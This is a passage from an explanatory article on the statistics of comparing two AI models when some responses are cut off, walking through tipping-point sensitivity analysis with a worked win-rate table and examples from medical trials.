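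If the developer estimates a different probability p from a resumed sample, they can use p and 1 − p in place of the two halves. With the sample above, p would be 0.44 for A. This improves the estimated win rate, but a reward model would still be trained on fragments labeled with verdicts on the full responses. The completed pairs in the sample are better training data because their verdicts apply to the text they contain.

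### Testing how much the missing verdicts matter

A developer who can't resume any responses can still calculate how wrong the recorded verdicts would have to be to change the conclusion. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) describes this *tipping-point analysis* as finding the assumptions under which an effect could change sign. For outcomes with two or more categories, *Remiod* (2022) shifts the log-odds by δ, which can't be estimated from the observed data, and repeats the analysis for several values of δ.

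In the example, A's win rate in the 300 pairs with a cut-off response is 35%. The table shows how A's overall win rate changes if finishing those responses would have shifted the log-odds by δ.

| δ | A's win rate in the 300 pairs | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 24.6% | 45.9% |
| 0 | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| +0.14 | 38.3% | 50.0% |
| +0.50 | 47.0% | 52.6% |
| +1.00 | 59.4% | 56.3% |

The tipping point is 0.14, which is only ten more wins for A out of 300. This is small compared with the earlier example of a 600-token response, where losing a good ending lowered the score by 0.8. The developer therefore shouldn't conclude from the 49% that B is better.

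That conclusion would have been doubtful anyway, because random variation makes a win rate from 1,000 pairs uncertain by about three percentage points. A would be clearly ahead only if δ were above about 0.57, and B only if δ were below about −0.33.

Oodally and colleagues warn against interpreting the size of a tipping point on its own, partly because it depends on how many outcomes are missing. If only 40 pairs had a cut-off response and A again needed ten more wins, its win rate in those pairs would have to rise from 35% to 60%, a shift of about 1.0. The ranking would be much less sensitive to the missing text, even though A trailed by the same number of wins.

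The analysis should also let the assumptions differ between the models. Leurent and colleagues analysed a weight-loss trial in which only 31% of the 537 participants had complete data. If the missing scores followed the same pattern as the observed ones, the programme had a 48% chance of being cost-effective. Lowering the filled-in quality-of-life scores by 10% in both groups reduced that chance only to 41%. Lowering them by 5% in just one group changed it to 19% or 75%, depending on the group.

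Some conclusions hold under a range of plausible assumptions about the missing data. *Pattern Mixture Sensitivity Analyses via Multiple Imputations for Non‐Ignorable Dropout* (Gorbach, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) examines memory and dementia in 4,394 people in Sweden, about half of whom missed some planned tests because they withdrew or died. The researchers tried several assumptions about how much faster memory declined after people left. In every case, worse memory and steeper decline were associated with a higher risk of dementia.

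Medical researchers usually have to rely on judgment about which shifts are plausible, but a developer can estimate the range from even a small sample of resumed responses. In the example, A's 44 wins out of 100 correspond to a δ of 0.38, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.8. If A is no longer available, the developer could resume responses from a similar model and use that range, preferably widened in case the two models end their answers differently.
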